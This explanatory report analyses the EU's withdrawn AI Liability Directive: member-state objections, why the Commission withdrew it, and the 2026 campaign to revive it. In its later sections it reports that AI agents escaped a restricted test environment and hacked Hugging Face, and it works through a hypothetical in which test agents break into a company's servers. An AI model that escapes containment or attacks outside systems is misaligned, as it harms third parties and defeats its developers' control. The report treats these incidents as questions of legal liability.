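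The AILD's defenders focused on what the revised PLD leaves out. In *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), the Brussels think tank CEPS warned of a "gaping hole" in the EU's AI rules and argued that dropping the proposal would also deny businesses legal certainty. Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, argued in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025) that the Commission's idea of simplification would harm competitiveness and consumers.

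The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body representing employers, trade unions and civil society, including consumer groups, had also backed the proposal. But its *Artificial intelligence liability directive* warned that judges and companies might interpret the proposal in different ways, and asked for clearer definitions. This makes the claim about legal certainty less convincing. The AILD would have left fault, damage and the standard of proof to national law, so a company selling across the EU would still have faced many different liability rules.

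### Did both laws do too little?

Some critics who wanted more protection also disliked having two laws. In his paper on the two proposals, Hacker wrote that the division between a fault-based AILD and a "supposedly strict" product liability law was fictional, and he proposed a single regulation instead.

The definition of a defect can bring product liability close to negligence. A court has to decide how safe people can expect an AI system to be, perhaps by comparing it with a human or with other AI systems. If the provider used the best available design and tested it properly, the court may well find no defect. The claimant then loses for much the same reason as in a negligence case. The development risk defence brings the two closer still.

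The comparison goes too far in some cases. A manufacturer that takes every reasonable precaution and still sells one faulty robot would be liable under the revised PLD but not under a fault-based law. But software customers usually all get the same program, so disputes will more often be about its design, where Hacker's criticism is strongest.

Hacker wanted "truly strict liability" only for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. For systems such as credit scoring, he thought rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation might be enough, because even a good scoring system rejects some applicants. The same reasoning applies to recruitment. If 200 people apply for a job, most will be rejected however well the software works, so a court needs a way to separate wrongful rejections from ordinary ones before awarding compensation.

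Hacker developed these ideas in the study by the European Parliament's research service, which Digital Policy Alert's *Published results of the complementary impact assessment* lists as published on 19 September 2024. The study covered general-purpose AI (models that people can use for many different tasks), combined fault-based with strict liability, and proposed turning the AILD into a regulation on software liability. The legal affairs committee discussed the study at a hearing on 30 January 2025, according to the European Parliament.

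A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would have avoided the delays that now affect the revised PLD. It might also have prevented some differences between national versions. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted tests that are easier to meet than the directive's "excessive difficulties", even though the directive generally forbids countries to go further. Covering all software would have spared courts from deciding whether a program counted as AI before they could help the claimant. But the regulation would have been a much larger law than the modest one IMCO had already objected to.

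IMCO was largely right that the revised PLD made the AILD unnecessary for people physically injured by a defective AI system. They can sue the manufacturer without proving fault, and the AILD would mainly have given them earlier access to evidence. The argument fails for people with claims against careless deployers, businesses that suffer damage, and people who suffer discrimination or financial loss. The AILD would have helped these claimants only where national law already recognised their claim. The overlap was a reason to limit the AILD to claims that the revised PLD does not cover, which would have answered much of the industry's objection to facing two regimes for one accident.

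## Why was the proposal withdrawn, and could it return?

The European Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD) because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text, as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported. National governments had been raising objections for most of a year, but a deadlock was still only a prediction because neither the Council nor the European Parliament had adopted a position.

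### The governments' objections

Parliament and the Council suspended work on the AILD until they had finished the AI Act, whose definitions and duties it borrowed. The Council's working party on civil law resumed work on the proposal on 17 May 2024, according to the Council's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2024). France later wrote that, at that meeting, most governments had expressed major reservations about continuing. In July the Commission updated the text to match the final AI Act, and in September Hungary, which then chaired the Council, asked governments for written comments.

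The Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (17 October 2024) contains replies from 14 of the 27 member states. Germany and Spain are not among them.

France opposed resuming negotiations. It said that French courts could already order the production of evidence and presume a causal link, and that victims of defective AI could rely on the revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD).

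It also criticized the presumption's exception for claimants who could obtain sufficient evidence and expertise. If an expert examined the system and reached no clear conclusion, the claimant would lose the presumption and still have no proof. A court could have avoided this by deciding that inconclusive expertise was not "sufficient", but only after the parties had argued the point.

Czechia already had several no-fault liability rules, for things such as vehicles, objects and business operations. It feared that a new law on fault-based liability would overshadow them. It also said that without any experience of such cases, nobody could judge whether the proposed rules were necessary.

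Belgium thought the AILD offered victims too little benefit to justify its complexity. In Belgian law, breaking a legal rule is in principle a fault, regardless of whom the rule was meant to protect. But the AILD's presumption would have applied only to breaches of duties intended to prevent the damage that occurred.

Belgium also thought the presumption would rarely help claimants against a company that had failed to monitor its system, because monitoring happens after the system produces an output and so cannot change it. That is true of a system's first error, but if a recruitment tool wrongly rejected women for six months, proper monitoring in the first month might have prevented most of the rejections.

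Denmark wanted to confine the AILD to high-risk systems and advised against anything stronger than a rebuttable presumption. It worried that a broader law would make suppliers of low-risk software pay for safeguards designed for high-risk systems. Belgium asked why victims of low-risk systems should have less protection. An amendment that satisfied both would have been hard to write.

Hungary tried to rescue the proposal with a much shorter Article 4, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024). If a claimant proved the defendant's fault, or the defendant defied a disclosure order, the court would presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have to prove that the output caused the damage. Hungary deleted the separate rules for high-risk systems, the reference to a duty of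 care, and the test of whether the fault was "reasonably likely" to have influenced the output.

This answered the complaints about complexity, but it also favoured claimants much more than the original did. A company with a proven lapse would have had to show that the lapse made no difference, even where it was unlikely to have mattered. Governments that thought the Commission's text went too far had little reason to prefer Hungary's.

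The working party discussed the AILD again on 11 November. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that a large share of governments saw no added value in it, and that France, Italy and Denmark were the most vocal opponents. Some asked whether to wait until overlapping laws applied. Even governments that supported the aim doubted the text's clarity and its fit with the AI Act, according to Bertuzzi's *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* (2024).

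France, Italy and Denmark, the three most vocal opponents, could not have blocked the AILD alone. A blocking minority in the Council normally needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 30%. One more large country, or two medium-sized ones, would have been enough. The three would probably have found that support, given how many governments were sceptical.

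### From announcement to withdrawal

Parliament kept working on the proposal after the announcement. Axel Voss, the centre-right German member in charge of it in the legal affairs committee (JURI), planned to publish a draft report on 4 June 2025. Parliament expected a committee vote in January 2026 and a full Parliament vote in February. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had also expressed interest in continuing.

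The internal market committee (IMCO) recommended rejection in May, and the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October. JURI then considered whether Parliament should challenge the withdrawal in court. On 3 December it decided against a challenge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

A challenge to the withdrawal would have had some legal basis. In *Council v Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal on which the Council has not yet acted, but must give its reasons and, if challenged, support them with convincing evidence or arguments. Parliament could have argued that the Commission withdrew the proposal before either Parliament or the Council had a negotiating position. The governments' comments from 2024 would have given the Commission a fairly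 strong answer.

### Competing explanations

The Council's resistance is the best documented explanation for the withdrawal. It was recorded months before the announcement, and the Commission has continued to cite it. However, it doesn't fully explain the timing. The Commission gave the same reason, "no foreseeable agreement", for abandoning its proposal on electronic privacy, but that proposal had been stuck since 2017, while the Council had seriously discussed the AILD for less than a year.

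The Commission's drive to simplify EU law partly explains the withdrawal. Simplification was a main theme of its 2025 work programme, which listed 37 proposals for withdrawal. A Commission looking for proposals to drop would naturally choose one that many governments disliked and that no institution had yet put much work into.

Voss suspected that industry lobbyists were behind the withdrawal. In *Updated key messages on AILD*, the insurers' federation Insurance Europe called for the proposal to be withdrawn if it added nothing to the AI Act and the revised PLD. It argued that nobody had shown that losses not covered by the revised PLD would be central to future AI claims. It also expected claimants to keep choosing the most favourable national courts, since the AILD would not have made tort law uniform. But several governments also complained of overlap, so we can't tell from the insurers'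 paper whose objections persuaded the Commission.

The case for American pressure rests mainly on timing. US Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day the Commission adopted its work programme. The speech can hardly have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission prepares the programme well in advance. The governments' written objections also predate Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024.

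Pressure from Washington in the preceding weeks could still have made the Commission more willing to withdraw the proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied this in an interview with the *Financial Times* that week and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive. Her answer supports the simplification explanation more than the official one.

### Protests and the forecast of fragmentation

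Lagodinsky, the German Green member, wrote that "the Commission isn’t simplifying — it’s surrendering", and predicted that national laws would become more fragmented. Voss made a similar point about the EU's 27 sets of liability rules. But Agence Europe reported that, while the proposal was still under discussion, Voss had told colleagues he would consider dropping it if it created no added value for businesses, consumers or governments.

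In spring 2025 Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped lead the AI Act negotiations, wrote to the Commission's president and two commissioners. They asked for an updated AILD in the digital simplification package due at the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The November package delayed part of the AI Act and contained no liability directive. The Commission had promised only to assess whether to make another proposal or choose "another type of approach".

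National laws still differ, and the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in January 2026 that fault-based claims about AI depend on national tort law. The governments' comments from 2024 show differences in how claimants can obtain evidence before a lawsuit. A French court can order disclosure in advance if the claimant has a legitimate reason, and a Danish court can take evidence in some circumstances. Czech law allows disclosure before a lawsuit only in competition cases, although courts can secure evidence that might otherwise be lost. Belgium said it had no such procedure.

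These differences existed before the withdrawal, but Lagodinsky forecast that fragmentation would grow. Italy's AI law of September 2025 offers some support for this forecast. It gave the government a year to adopt further rules, including rules to protect injured people and possibly reallocate the burden of proof based on the AI Act's risk categories. Such rules could give Italian claimants much of the help that the AILD would have given claimants across the EU.

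German rules, by contrast, are moving closer to those of other countries, because the liability law Germany's parliament passed in October 2026 implements the revised PLD. One Italian mandate is weak evidence that national rules are diverging. The AILD would not necessarily have prevented that mandate, because it would have let countries adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

### The 2026 campaign for new rules

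The debate revived after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left enforcement uncertain, according to a *New York Times* analysis summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission had begun looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

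Voss complained that the Commission had neglected liability since the start of its term, and other members proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to handle autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Benifei objected that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating anyone.

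Members also called for the directive's revival in a written question to the Commission, E-10-2026-003743. The full Parliament discussed the subject on 22 October during a debate on global AI governance. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, said the Commission had supported the AILD but had met "big reluctance by the Council" and had not expected an agreement soon. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that he also pointed to the AI Act and the revised PLD as laws that already cover some aspects of liability.

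Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please Trump, a political charge she made without new evidence of American influence.

Van Sparrentak also compared AI with an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the revised PLD already treats defective AI products much like defective chargers. Her proposal to cover testing addresses a more serious gap.

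Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, said the Greens and Socialists were "living [on] a completely different planet" in asking for more regulation. She said the Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her argument doesn't address Benifei's point about compensation. Some of the Act's rules have also yet to take effect. For example, certain users of high-risk systems won't have to assess the impact on fundamental rights until December 2027.

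Support for liability rules also came from within the AI industry. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The pressure continued in November. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) notes that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, raised a different kind of harm at a seminar on children who form attachments to chatbots. Its *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) cites the Commission's promise to assess a new proposal and calls for that assessment to consider how easily families can obtain redress.

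The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act and a Quantum Act that month, but Pliauškaitė listed no new liability proposal among the month's initiatives in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, published on 3 December.

Only the Commission can propose such a law, so any return would have to start there. Parliament can formally request a proposal, and the Commission must explain any refusal. But Socialists and Greens hold only about a quarter of the seats, so even a request would need votes from the liberals and some of the centre-right. National governments would also have to agree to any new proposal.

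The hacking incidents provide some of the experience that Czechia said lawmakers lacked, but they don't fix the faults that France and Belgium found in the text. A narrower law on dangerous testing therefore seems more likely than a revival of the 2022 proposal, although the Commission has committed to neither.

### A company hacked during a test

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased AI model, agents running on it break into a European software company's servers, and the company loses a week's business. No court has ruled on such a claim under either directive, so the answer depends on how one reads the texts.

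The company would have no claim under the revised PLD, which compensates only individuals. One of its customers might have one if the attack destroyed her private files. But the developer would escape liability if it proved that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A test on servers in California would not meet that definition, though a customer could argue that a test in Paris did.

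The revised PLD could even work against the hacked company. If the attackers used a security flaw in software that the company had sold, the customer could sue the company as the manufacturer of a defective product. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced even if a third party exploited the flaw. The company would then have to try to recover the money from the AI developer under national law.

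The AILD would have let businesses claim compensation, but its disclosure order would probably not have helped them. The order applied only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model under test is not normally one. France had complained that Article 3, which provided for the order, left out the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

The presumption of causality covered all AI systems, so the company could have tried to use it. For systems that are not high-risk, the AILD applied the presumption only if a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. A court might well have found that here, because the agents acted autonomously and the developer holds the records. The company would also have had to prove that the developer broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage. Such a duty would be hard to find in the AI Act because of its exemption for testing,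 so the company would probably have relied on a general duty of care in national law.

The presumption would have helped the company prove causation, which is probably the easier part of its case. If the developer left its agents an open route to the internet, a judge may readily accept that this contributed to the break-in. The company would mainly struggle to find out what precautions the developer took, and for that it would still depend on national rules of evidence. A French court with jurisdiction over the developer might order disclosure before a lawsuit, but a Belgian court could not.

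The AILD would in any case have come too late for the incidents of 2026. Even if Parliament had voted in February 2026 as planned and the Council had agreed at once, the two-year transposition period would have run into 2028.
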